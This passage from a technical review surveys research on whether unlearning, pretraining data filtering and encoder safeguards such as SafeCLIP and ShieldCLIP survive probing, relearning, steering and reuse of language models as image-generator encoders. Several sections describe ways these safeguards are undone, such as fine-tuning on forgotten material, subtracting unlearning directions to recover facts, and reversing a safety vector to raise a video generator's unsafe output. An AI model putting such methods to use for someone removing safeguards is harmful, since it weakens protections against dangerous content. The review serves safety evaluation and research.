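In one case from MUSE-News, the NPO model gave 2004 as the year of an event, while a probe at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005. The two answers are close enough that the probe's could be a lucky guess, so the evidence for leakage has to come from the averages. Reisizadeh and colleagues plot these by layer, but they have no control model that never saw the forgotten material. Their probes are also large, with about 131 million weights each for Llama-2-7B. If the questions were split at random, most TOFU authors appeared in both the training and the test sets, and a probe that learned an author's nationality in training could then guess the birthplace. Some of what the probes recovered may therefore have come from their own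 training.

The same paper proposes a fix called PARS, which trains the model against probes. At each step the probes improve at extracting the unwanted text from several layers, and the model's weights change to make them worse at it. Writing $\mathcal{L}_f$ for the usual forgetting loss, $\mathcal{L}_r$ for the loss that preserves other abilities and $\mathcal{L}_p$ for the total error of the best probes at the chosen layers $L_p$, training minimises

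$$\mathcal{L}_f + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p.$$

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested how well each method's unlearning lasted by fine-tuning the unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten material. The table gives scores before and after this relearning. The TOFU score is the percentage of answers that match the truth, and the MUSE-News score measures overlap with the original articles.

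| Method | TOFU | MUSE-News |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 26.7 | 56.3 |
| GradDiff | 22.4 → 31.9 | 22.5 → 73.2 |
| NPO | 18.6 → 20.4 | 0.3 → 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 → 22.4 | 13.9 → 78.9 |
| RMU | 17.4 → 26.4 | not tested |
| SURE | not tested | 0.0 → 39.5 |
| SAM | not tested | 0.0 → 41.3 |
| PARS | 13.0 → 20.4 | 0.9 → 26.8 |

PARS did best on MUSE-News after relearning and tied with NPO on TOFU. The paper's introduction claims larger gains, including perfect forgetting on TOFU. PARS also leaks through ordinary text, since a score that allows 64 sampled answers per TOFU question fell only from 84.3 to 73.7. It trains against probes at particular layers, 24 to 30 in Llama-2-7B, so it would give no direct protection against a component that reads layer 10.

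Several models scored higher after relearning than the original model did before unlearning. GradDiff on MUSE-News, for example, scored 73.2 against the original model's 56.3. These models must therefore have learned something new during relearning, so a rebound in the score isn't enough to show that the old knowledge survived unlearning. It would help to test only on material left out of the relearning, and to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge.

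### Unlearning in the later layers

When a component reads a model's middle layer, it matters where in the model unlearning takes effect. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B the facts in one or more languages, then trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about 1% of the dataset's fictional authors. In the Qwen model that learned the facts in English, the score on English questions about those authors fell from 93 to about 3.

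They then compared the state of the last prompt token before and after unlearning. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the two states pointed in almost the same direction, with a somewhat larger change for Chinese. They diverged sharply only in the later layers. If other models behave the same way, this kind of unlearning would leave much of the input to some image generators almost unchanged. FLUX.2 Klein, for example, uses layers 9, 18 and 27 of a 36-layer language model, and two of those are in the first two-thirds.

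Two states can point in nearly the same direction and still differ. Even unrelated questions have fairly similar states in these models, and a two-dimensional plot showed the Chinese states separating by layer 10. The answers may also come from later layers, in which case the unchanged states never contained them.

To check whether the knowledge was still in the model, Xiang and colleagues made a second model unlearn a different set of authors and computed the average change in its states. They then subtracted a multiple of that change from the first unlearned model's states while it answered questions. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, while random vectors had a much weaker effect. The vector came from English questions about other authors, so it could hardly have contained the missing facts, yet it also worked in the other four languages. Sharma and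 Trivedi (2026) also recover unlearned knowledge in *Representational Inertia*, but their test is weaker because they insert states from the model before unlearning, and those states could supply the knowledge themselves.

The 50% and 90% figures are best cases, because Xiang and colleagues tuned the intervention's strength on the same questions they used to evaluate it. The method also requires the model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that model can ask it directly. They tested a few simple facts that the models had learned through fine-tuning, and they caution that knowledge from pretraining may respond differently.

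Xiang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on a common kind of evidence for erasure. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) plots the states before and after unlearning, and presents the separate clusters they form as confirmation that its method removes the information. Xiang and colleagues also saw separate clusters in models whose answers they could partly recover.

### A network small enough to trace

Following one fact through a language model is hard, so Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (*Hidden, Not Deleted*, 2026) used a far simpler network, which compresses 16 input numbers into 4 hidden ones and then reconstructs the inputs. They trained it to stop reconstructing one input, B, while still reconstructing the other 15. Each output is $\text{ReLU}(u \cdot h + b)$, where ReLU turns negative values into zero and $b$ is a constant called the bias.

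The main experiment held the compressing half of the network fixed, so the hidden state $h$ could not change. B's output fell to almost zero. Restoring its old bias, a single number, then raised the score for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fixing $h$ guaranteed that the information survived there, so the new finding is that a very small change to the readout recovered much of it.

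Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with the absolute value of the suppressed score. This raised B's output but did not recover the ability to detect B. The network responded more strongly to inputs without B than to inputs with it, and the detection score was 0.159. Anyone claiming to have recovered unlearned knowledge should therefore also test inputs for which the correct answer is "absent".

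The main result also failed in several variations:

- With an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias brought the score only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression.
- With a smooth function in place of ReLU, B's output shrank to about a twentieth of its size but still detected B as well as before.
- When the compressing half could change as well, a simple linear probe fell from 0.867 to 0.511, and restoring the bias achieved nothing. A more flexible probe still scored 0.722, down from 0.931, but adding a little noise to the hidden state reduced it to chance.

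In the last variation, it is unclear whether to call B suppressed or erased. A component that computes a linear function of $h$ would find almost nothing, but a more flexible one would find something if the states had no noise.

Samanta and colleagues also found that training only the other 15 outputs reduced the size of B's contribution to $h$ from 0.2 to 0.0025, because B was interfering with the reconstruction of the other inputs. When they set B to zero in the training inputs, its contribution didn't shrink. So training that preserves a model's other abilities could help erase unwanted knowledge, at least when that knowledge isn't useful for anything else. B was statistically independent of the other inputs in this network, whereas facts about dangerous viruses are closely related to ordinary biology. Samanta and colleagues warn that their study does not establish that unlearning in language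 models follows the same dynamics.

One of their points does have a counterpart in language models. If B and another input lie along the same direction in $h$, removing that direction removes both. Wybitul and Rudner (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six language models with 254 million parameters each, which differed in how separately they stored biology and other knowledge. For the same amount of forgetting, the damage to other knowledge in the most separated models was roughly a quarter as large under two of three unlearning methods and 1.3 times smaller under the third.

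### Methods that change the hidden states

The case against unlearning is weaker if the method targets hidden states to begin with. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is the standard example. Developers choose a layer $l$, a random vector $u$ of length 1 and a scale $c$. They then fine-tune the model to minimise a loss that *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives as

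$$\lVert h^{(l)}(x_U) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert h^{(l)}(x_R) - h_0^{(l)}(x_R) \rVert^2.$$

Here $x_U$ is a text on the unwanted topic, $x_R$ is an ordinary text, and $h_0$ is the state in the original model. The first term pulls the states for unwanted texts towards a single point, and the second keeps other states where they were. The scale $c$ sets how far the states for unwanted texts should move. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a later version, AdapRMU, that adjusts $c$ to the size of the states.

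If the first term reached zero, all unwanted texts would produce identical states at layer $l$, and a component reading that layer couldn't distinguish them. That would be erasure, at least at that layer. In practice, the states keep some of their differences. RMU also leaves any layers below the ones it updates unchanged, so a component reading those layers would receive the same states as before.

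RMU performs well against linear probes and on multiple-choice tests. On WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%, it reduced accuracy to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But Reisizadeh and colleagues found that their text-writing probes recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two. A model can fail a multiple-choice test just by ranking a few options badly, while its hidden states may still contain the content of the answer.

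Relearning also nearly eliminated RMU's effect on TOFU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests this may happen because RMU mostly moves the states along directions in which they already vary a lot, and fine-tuning easily reverses such changes. The paper proposes a variant that pushes them only along directions in which they vary little. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) introduces two other versions of representation misdirection and reports that they may not truly erase knowledge and are not robust to attempts to recover it.

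Unlearning methods that target the model's output have the same weakness. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned a SimNPO model on 40 of the forgotten examples, and within 32 steps the model had closed 53% of the gap with the original model.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also keep dangerous texts out of the training data, so that the model never learns what they contain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the last phase of training, they used a less strict filter that passed flagged documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones.

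They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that makes the model's states for harmful texts orthogonal to the original states at six layers. Both methods greatly reduced scores on WMDP-Bio questions and had little effect on general abilities. The filtered models performed at chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

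The filtered models and those with safeguards added after pretraining differed much more after fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as the others. A filtered model has to learn the facts from the new text, whereas a model with added safeguards may only need to regain access to facts it already has.

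In another test, they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. This quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. Developers who turn a chat model into an embedding model also often train it further on harmless text. LLM2Vec, for example, uses sentences from Wikipedia. Its training is shorter and has a different objective, so the effect may not carry over, but converting an unlearned model could unintentionally undo the unlearning.

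Filtering was less reliable against attacks on hidden states. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the hidden states at five layers that would make a model answer 32 questions correctly, then tested the altered model on other questions. The changes worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect they had found a general trick for multiple-choice tests. One such trick, always choosing the longest answer, scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio test.

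A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question along with an abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but circuit breaking prevented this. Neither filtering nor circuit breaking, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model.

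*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering viral proteins out of the pretraining data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins without harming their performance on others. The effect was greater in larger models.

### Finding knowledge, using it and gaining from it

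The evidence so far is mostly about whether probes can find unlearned knowledge. Even if a probe can find it, another component may not be able to use it, and a user may not gain from it even when a component can.

Some components, such as an image generator or the new vector $w$ of a reward model, resemble probes because they could learn to read a direction that the chat model's $W$ does not use. They would do so only if their own training rewarded it, and training an image generator on captioned pictures is unlikely to reward extracting an author's birthplace.

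When a model is used as a retriever, its own knowledge may hardly matter, because it has to recognise that a document answers a query, and the document already contains the dangerous information. The experiment with scientific abstracts suggests that filtering might do little to prevent such retrieval, and that a method that disrupts the model's internal states for dangerous texts might do more. However, that experiment measured written answers to questions, and a model could fail at those and still place related texts close together.

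These results don't show whether a user would gain anything. To train their probes, Reisizadeh and colleagues needed the correct answers to most of the questions, which an attacker looking for those answers wouldn't have. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself, so a high score doesn't mean a model could help someone build a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little.

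No published study seems to have compared an unlearned language model with its original when both are used as text encoders or embedding models. The *Deep Ignorance* models would suit such a comparison because O'Brien and colleagues released versions with filtering, with circuit breaking, with both and with neither. Researchers could turn each version into an embedding model in the same way, without repeating the pretraining.

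## Retraining and steering experiments on text encoders

If a safeguard still works in a text encoder, it should make the image generator's pictures safer. Researchers can test this by training the same generator several times with different encoders and counting the unsafe pictures. They can also keep a finished generator and change the vectors it receives, which takes much less compute. Both kinds of experiment exist, but they test safeguards other than the refusal training of a chat model.

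### One image generator with three encoders

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how unsafe training pictures affect an image generator's output. They trained PRX, a generator with 1.2 billion parameters, many times with the same settings. Their training set contained 7.94 million captioned, AI-generated pictures, of which the safety classifier LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% as unsafe. They trained one generator on the whole set and another on only the unflagged pictures, then repeated both runs with other frozen text encoders.

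The default encoder was T5-Gemma, a language model from Google. The alternatives were CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to treat unsafe captions like harmless ones. Each finished generator drew pictures for 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts intended to elicit unsafe pictures in nine categories, such as violence, nudity and self-harm. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each of four classifiers rated unsafe.

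| Encoder | Unfiltered data, LlavaGuard | Filtered data, LlavaGuard | Filtered, LlamaGuard-3 | Filtered, ShieldGemma | Filtered, Stable Diffusion Safety Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 20.6 | 16.6 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| CLIP | 18.5 | 14.7 | 7.7 | 17.2 | 9.2 |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 5.9 |

The paper emphasises that SafeCLIP lowers the unsafe rate by 42% compared with T5-Gemma, but those two encoders differ in architecture, size and training. Compared with CLIP, its matched counterpart, SafeCLIP lowered the rate by 5.1 percentage points (35%) with filtered data and by 5.5 points with unfiltered data. Picture quality scores were almost the same with either of these two encoders, so SafeCLIP did not lower the rate by making the pictures worse.

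This matched comparison was more demanding because the generator could learn to undo the safeguard. The unfiltered data included about 96,000 unsafe pictures, yet SafeCLIP's advantage was about the same with and without them. Friedrich and colleagues also trained T5-Gemma generators on data with up to 9.6% unsafe pictures, where the unsafe rate reached 26.4%, but they did not try SafeCLIP with such data.

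Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. When Friedrich and colleagues repeated the filtered T5-Gemma condition with different random seeds for training and image generation, the rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. The 1.9-point gap between T5-Gemma and CLIP is much smaller than that spread, while SafeCLIP's 9.6% is below the lowest repeat. The published grid of repeats may contain an error, since its first row and first column list the same five values. A later rerun with two training seeds gave 15.6% both times on a smaller set of prompts. The paper reports no repeats for CLIP or SafeCLIP, so the size of SafeCLIP's benefit is uncertain. However, the benefit appears with both training sets and all four classifiers.

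Even SafeCLIP and filtered data together left 9.6% of the pictures unsafe. Unsafe pictures that the filter missed in the training data explain little of this. With T5-Gemma, a stricter filter that discarded every picture flagged by at least one of the four classifiers lowered the rate only from 16.6% to 13.6%, and training on filtered photographs from the web raised it to 23.1%. Generators can apparently combine elements learned from harmless pictures into unsafe ones. The problem is also confined to prompts that seek unsafe pictures, because on harmless prompts every generator with T5-Gemma produced about 1% unsafe pictures, whatever its training data.

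Developers often fine-tune a finished generator to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 pictures that all four classifiers rated safe, then tested the fine-tuned generators on 4,000 of the prompts. In the filtered-data generators, the unsafe rate rose from 15.8% to 24.5% with T5-Gemma and from 9.2% to 18.6% with SafeCLIP. The gap between the two narrowed only slightly, from 6.6 to 5.9 points, but the SafeCLIP generator was now less safe than the T5-Gemma one had been before fine-tuning. The paper suggests that fine-tuning makes pictures more realistic and that this alone raises the measured rate. The comparison uses a short run of 1,000 steps because a longer one caused artefacts in the SafeCLIP generator's pictures that triggered the classifier.

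The T5-Gemma encoder was probably a pretrained model, not a chat model. The paper calls it only T5-Gemma-2B, but Photoroom's model page for *prx-1024-t2i-beta*, a generator from the same PRX family, lists the encoder as T5-Gemma-2B-2B-UL2, where UL2 is a training objective. According to Google's *T5Gemma* announcement, the family includes both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, and the name on the PRX page has no mark of instruction tuning. If the encoder was the pretrained version, none of the three encoders was ever a chat model. The study shows that a safeguard in an encoder can survive the training of a new generator, but it does not compare a chat model with the same model before chat training.

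### Safeguards designed for encoders

SafeCLIP had an advantage over refusal training in this role, because its training targets the vectors that the generator reads. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the general goal of such methods as

$$T_\theta(p_u) \to T_0(p_s).$$

Here $T_0$ is the original encoder, $T_\theta$ is the one in training, $p_u$ is an unsafe prompt and $p_s$ is a harmless counterpart. For a prompt about a murder victim on a pavement, $T_\theta$ might produce the vectors that $T_0$ produced for a man asleep on a pavement. The generator, which has no safety training of its own, then receives a familiar input and draws the sleeping man. An exact match would erase the unsafe content at this readout.

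Another method, AdvUnlearn, takes the generator's response into account. As *SafeText* (2025) describes it, AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the encoder until the generator treats an unsafe prompt almost as if there were no prompt. A diffusion model works by predicting the noise in an unfinished picture $z_t$, so the aim is

$$\epsilon(z_t, T_\theta(p_u)) \approx \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt. For harmless prompts, the prediction should stay close to what it was before. One reason to adjust the encoder, according to *SafeText*, is that changes to the diffusion model itself tend to alter the pictures for harmless prompts substantially.

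Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, improved on SafeCLIP by correcting its training labels. To train SafeCLIP, its developers had a language model rewrite harmless captions into unsafe ones, generated a picture from each, and treated all of this material as unsafe. But a caption about fraud can produce a harmless picture of an office. In the larger dataset built for ShieldCLIP, with 195,000 groups of real and generated captions and pictures, 39% of the generated pairs combined a safe item with an unsafe one. ShieldCLIP labels captions and pictures separately and redirects only the unsafe ones. For captions, the main terms of its training loss are

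$$-\cos\big(T_\theta(t_s),\, T_0(t_s)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad -\cos\big(T_\theta(t_u),\, T_0(t_s)\big).$$

The first term keeps a safe caption $t_s$ at its original position, and the second moves an unsafe caption $t_u$ to the original position of its safe counterpart. Further terms preserve the links between captions and pictures and keep unrelated captions apart.

The researchers then placed ShieldCLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator that uses CLIP, and left the rest of the generator unchanged. On I2P, a benchmark of about 4,700 user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 38.1% to 3.5%, compared with 21.8% for SafeCLIP. The two classifiers used to measure this had also labelled ShieldCLIP's training pictures, which could have favoured it, so the researchers repeated the evaluation with another classifier, LlavaGuard.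 The rate then fell from 24.8% to 1.8% with ShieldCLIP, compared with 11.5% for SafeCLIP. In SDXL, a later generator, ShieldCLIP reduced the rate from 33.6% to 4.6% under the original classifiers.

Both the new data and the new training objective helped. The I2P rate was 7.4% with the old data and the new objective, and 8.1% with the new data and SafeCLIP's objective. Twenty human annotators compared pictures from the two encoders and preferred ShieldCLIP's for safety and for preserving the meaning of the prompt.

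A low unsafe rate can also come from a broken generator. When Poppi and colleagues trained ShieldCLIP with the cosine terms alone, only 2.8% of pictures for prompts from their own dataset were unsafe, but pictures generated from ordinary captions no longer matched them. Their match score was 0.096, compared with 0.255 for the final version. Among usable versions, stronger redirection reduced the unsafe rate from 3.3% at the mildest setting to 0.7% at the strongest, but it also lowered the match score from 0.258 to 0.241 and made the pictures less like real photographs.

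Two studies of SafeCLIP hint that its protection may weaken when a generator is trained with it. Judged by LlavaGuard, SafeCLIP cut the unsafe rate by 54% when it replaced CLIP in an already trained Stable Diffusion, but by only 35% when Friedrich and colleagues trained new generators with each encoder. The new generators may have partly learned to compensate for the safeguard. However, the studies also used different prompts, generators and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

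ShieldCLIP's benefits extended to other systems that use its vectors. When it replaced the image encoder in the chat model LLaVA, the share of harmful descriptions on one set of unsafe photographs fell from 58.6% to 12.5%. In a search test, the share of unsafe text queries whose top result was a harmful picture fell from 95.2% to 3.5%. However, ShieldCLIP stays compatible with systems built on CLIP by keeping harmless captions close to their old vectors. This should also make it easy to put the original CLIP back, so a user who has the weights could probably remove the safeguard.

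### Removing one direction and adding another

Steering alters the encoder's states while the system runs, without changing its weights. Two steering experiments seem to disagree. In one, removing an "unsafe" direction had no effect on the pictures, and in the other, adding a safety direction made them much safer.

Friedrich and colleagues ran the removal experiment to find out why a generator trained on filtered data still draws unsafe pictures. They computed the average T5-Gemma states for 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts and took the difference as the unsafe direction. With $\hat{d}$ as that direction scaled to length 1, they replaced the encoder's output $h$ with

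$$h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}.$$

They then generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before the direction was removed, 16.8% after, and 15.4% when a random direction was removed instead. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so removing the direction had no detectable effect.

The paper concludes that no single linear feature of the encoder accounts for the remaining unsafe pictures, and that the generator itself is the more likely source. The experiment supports only the first conclusion. The encoder's output has to represent what the prompt describes, and it can do so in many dimensions at once, so removing the unsafe direction may still leave everything the generator needs to draw a wound or a weapon.

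In the addition experiment, from *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi and colleagues learned a safety direction in one language model and used it in image generators with different encoders. They started from 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pair describing nearly the same scene in a safe and an unsafe version. One pair contrasts a man lying still on a city pavement at night with a bloodied corpse in the same place. To compute the source direction $v_s$, they averaged the source model's final-layer states over each prompt's tokens, then took the average difference between the safe and unsafe prompts. The direction therefore represents a difference between scenes, not a tendency to refuse.

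The states of two models have different sizes and coordinates, so Poppi and colleagues needed a map $M$ between them. They fitted it on harmless texts only, mostly picture captions and encyclopedia text, by running each text through both models. They then adjusted the length of the mapped direction and added it to the encoder's state for every token:

$$v_t = \beta\,\lVert v_s \rVert\,\frac{M(v_s)}{\lVert M(v_s) \rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_t.$$

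The factor $\beta$ is the typical size of the encoder's states divided by that of the source model's states, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The experiments used $\alpha = 3$ for Z-Image-Turbo and $\alpha = 5$ for the other generators.

The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B as the source and two kinds of map, a rotation and a linear map fitted by regression. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe pictures on I2P, followed by a score for how well pictures match harmless captions.

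| Generator | Unchanged | Random vector | Safety direction, regression | Safety direction, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-schnell | 30.7 / 0.319 | 28.1 / 0.313 | 11.0 / 0.306 | 3.8 / 0.308 |
| Flux.1-dev | 28.6 / 0.309 | 29.9 / 0.306 | 12.4 / 0.297 | 3.5 / 0.284 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4 / 0.332 | 22.2 / 0.279 | 17.1 / 0.319 | 8.7 / 0.297 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4 / 0.319 | 17.1 / 0.274 | 10.5 / 0.287 | 0.2 / 0.249 |

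The random vector, used as a control, had little effect on the Flux models but cut the unsafe rate by more than 40% in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, the two generators with Qwen language models as encoders. It also made their pictures match harmless captions much less well, so part of the apparent safety gain probably came from damage. The safety direction did better than the random vector on both measures in Qwen-Image, as did the regression version in Z-Image-Turbo. The rotation version's 0.2% unsafe rate in Z-Image-Turbo is less impressive because it came with the worst match score in the table.

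The Flux results show that an encoder doesn't need chat training to have a usable safety direction. In those models, the researchers steered only the T5 encoder, which was never a chat model. A direction computed from T5's own states reduced the unsafe rate in Flux.1-schnell from 30.7% to 8.5%. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that directions for moral content mostly form in pretraining. The approach also worked in the video generator Wan2.2, where the unsafe rate was about 7% at $\alpha = 5$. Reversing the vector can make a generator more dangerous, and Wan2.2's unsafe rate was about 75% at $\alpha = -3$.

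A simple calculation shows how adding and removing can have such different effects. Suppose the average unsafe prompt is at position 3 along the unsafe direction and the average safe prompt is at 1. Removing the direction sets both to 0. Adding the safety vector moves the unsafe prompt towards the safe side by $\alpha$ times the gap of 2. With $\alpha = 1$ it reaches 1, the safe average. With $\alpha = 5$ it reaches −7, which is probably far outside the range of ordinary prompts. Removal takes away one piece of information about the prompt, while addition introduces a strong signal that was never in it, so a generator can easily respond to addition but not to removal. The two experiments also used different encoders, generators and prompts, which may account for some of the contrast.

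The removal result therefore doesn't prove that an encoder's safety-related states are irrelevant to the pictures. Neither experiment used a refusal direction, so neither shows whether refusal training affects the pictures.

### Instructions not to draw something

Developers of chat products often restrict a model with instructions, such as a system message telling it to avoid a topic. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, tested whether this also works for image generators. They asked Stable Diffusion to forget everything about a concept, such as Vincent van Gogh, and then to draw it. A chat model might follow the first instruction and decline the second, but Stable Diffusion still produced van Gogh's face and brushwork. Asking instead for a picture with none of van Gogh's style did not work either.

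To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each prompt's CLIP vector and the vector for a plain photo of the concept. Across ten concepts, the instruction to forget reduced the similarity by only 0.045 on average. Prompts with the instruction stayed about as close to the concept as control prompts that just repeated its name. Deleting the concept's name from the prompt reduced the similarity by 0.241, while deleting the words of the instruction changed it by 0.027.

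The instruction also failed in the generator. Zhang and colleagues generated eight pictures per concept with each type of prompt, and the instruction changed the pictures' similarity to the concept by less than 0.001. The generator attended somewhat to the words of the instruction while drawing, but its attention to the concept's name hardly fell.

A chat model can act on an instruction when it writes its reply, but a text encoder writes no reply. It turns the whole prompt into vectors, and the generator uses the instruction as more content for the picture. An instruction to leave out blood may therefore act only as a mention of blood. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) likewise notes that negatively phrased prompts can be enough to trigger harmful pictures.

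These results cover only ten concepts and CLIP-style encoders. A large language model probably represents negation better, and a generator trained on its states might learn to follow it. Qwen-Image already passes a system message through its encoder. Researchers would need to test whether adding a sentence about avoiding violence to that message has any effect, because the same model's behaviour in a chat doesn't show this.

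### Evidence from released generators

Comparisons of released systems show how complete systems behave, but they are weaker evidence about encoders because the systems differ in many other ways. Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts through 17 open image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm content increased most steeply, while nudity stayed flat.

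The trend could have several causes. Over roughly the same years, developers increasingly replaced CLIP and T5 with large language models, which may have made generators less safe. Newer generators also draw more realistically and follow prompts more closely, so a prompt for an unsafe picture is more likely to succeed. Training data and developers' policies changed as well. The flat line for nudity is consistent with developers filtering sexual pictures but not other categories. Size by itself seems to matter little, since a PRX model three times larger had almost the same unsafe rates, 16.3% with filtered data and 19.7% with unfiltered data.

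*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compares two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five generators built on multimodal language models, which handle both text and pictures. It concludes that the multimodal models are more prone to producing unsafe pictures, and its figures support this for most models and prompt sets. Among the exceptions, two of the multimodal models, Janus and TokenFlow, scored lower (0.390 and 0.397) than the Stable Diffusion models (0.410 and 0.430) with one classifier and a set of short, template-based prompts. That classifier agreed with human labels on only 73.5% of pictures, compared with 89.2% for the study's main classifier.

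The same study tested whether the difference arises because the language part of a multimodal model makes prompts more toxic before the model draws them. The researchers asked three of the models to rephrase a set of unsafe prompts. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the average fell from 0.368 to 0.247 for Bagel, 0.210 for Janus and 0.117 for Janus Pro. This counts against the explanation, although the models do not necessarily draw from anything like their written paraphrases. Milder paraphrases evidently don't guarantee safer pictures, since Janus Pro's paraphrases were the mildest of the three, but its pictures for the same set of prompts had the highest unsafe score of all seven generators on the less accurate classifier, at 0.657.

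*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It tested models on 6,802 risky requests for text or pictures, and three language models judged the results. The table gives the percentage of harmful results for plain text requests.

| Model | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen-Image (pictures), Qwen2.5-VL (text) | 73.1 | 48.7 |
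| Show-o | 60.6 | 15.5 |
| Show-o2 | 65.8 | 54.1 |

The Qwen row comes close to testing the same chat model in two roles, since Qwen2.5-VL is also the text encoder in Qwen-Image. But Lee and colleagues wrote the picture requests from one set of 781 harmful goals and the text requests from another set of 1,226, with different categories of harm. The 24-point gap could reflect easier picture requests or stricter judging of pictures. Qwen2.5-VL also produced harmful text for nearly half of the requests, so it did not refuse very reliably even as a chat model, the role it was trained for. Lee and colleagues had phrased the requests to look less blatant, which may be why the model does so much worse here than on plainly harmful requests.

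From Show-o to Show-o2, the harmful rate rose by almost 39 points for text but only 5 for pictures. If safety in writing carried over directly to pictures, Show-o should have had a much lower picture rate than Show-o2. The researchers suspect that Show-o2's different underlying language model contributed to the change, but Show-o2 is also more capable. Show-o may avoid harmful text partly because it follows complicated requests badly.

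The commercial systems have separate safeguards for text and images. When GPT-5 declined a text request, it mostly did so by writing a refusal. GPT-5 and Gemini blocked image requests only at the system level, by returning an error or no output. Lee and colleagues suggest that extra filters around the image generator may be responsible. A low unsafe rate for such a product is therefore weak evidence that the language model inside it contributes any safety.

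UniSAFE also reports that more capable models tend to be less safe. Across four models, scores on a test of multimodal understanding had a correlation of 0.96 with harmful text, and picture-generation ability had a correlation of 0.53 with harmful pictures. Capability is a plausible confounder in all these comparisons, but four models are too few to estimate its effect.

### Base, chat and refusal-removed encoders

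No published study seems to have tested the same image generator with a base language model, the chat model made from it, and that chat model with refusal removed. This comparison would settle whether refusal training in a text encoder makes pictures safer. Wang and colleagues came closest with a pair of generators, one using Mistral-7B and the other its instruction-tuned version, but they measured only how well pictures followed prompts.

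The base and chat models in such a test would differ in everything that chat training changed, including how well they understand instructions. The chat model and its refusal-removed version differ much less, so if the system produced more unsafe pictures with one than with the other, the difference would be easier to attribute to refusal. Researchers would still need to check the removal, since several directions can control refusal and removing one can disturb other abilities.

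A first step that takes little compute would be to swap each of the three encoders into an already trained generator such as Z-Image, using the chat model with a random direction removed as a control. The results for random vectors in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo show why this control is necessary, and why the researchers should also score how well the pictures match harmless prompts. A fuller test would train a new generator for each encoder. If a difference in safety appeared after the swap but disappeared after retraining, training would have made the generator compensate for the safeguard.

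Retraining takes less compute than it used to. Wang and colleagues' generators each took more than 5,000 GPU hours, while the 21 pretraining runs in the main part of *No Safe Dose* averaged about 120. At that rate, training with three encoders and five random seeds each would take roughly 1,800 GPU hours, plus the extra compute needed to run a larger encoder. PRX is also moving towards the encoders in question, as its later pixel-based version uses Qwen3-VL in place of T5-Gemma, according to the model page for Photoroom's *prxpixel-t2i*.

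## Benchmark tests of embedding models and retrievers

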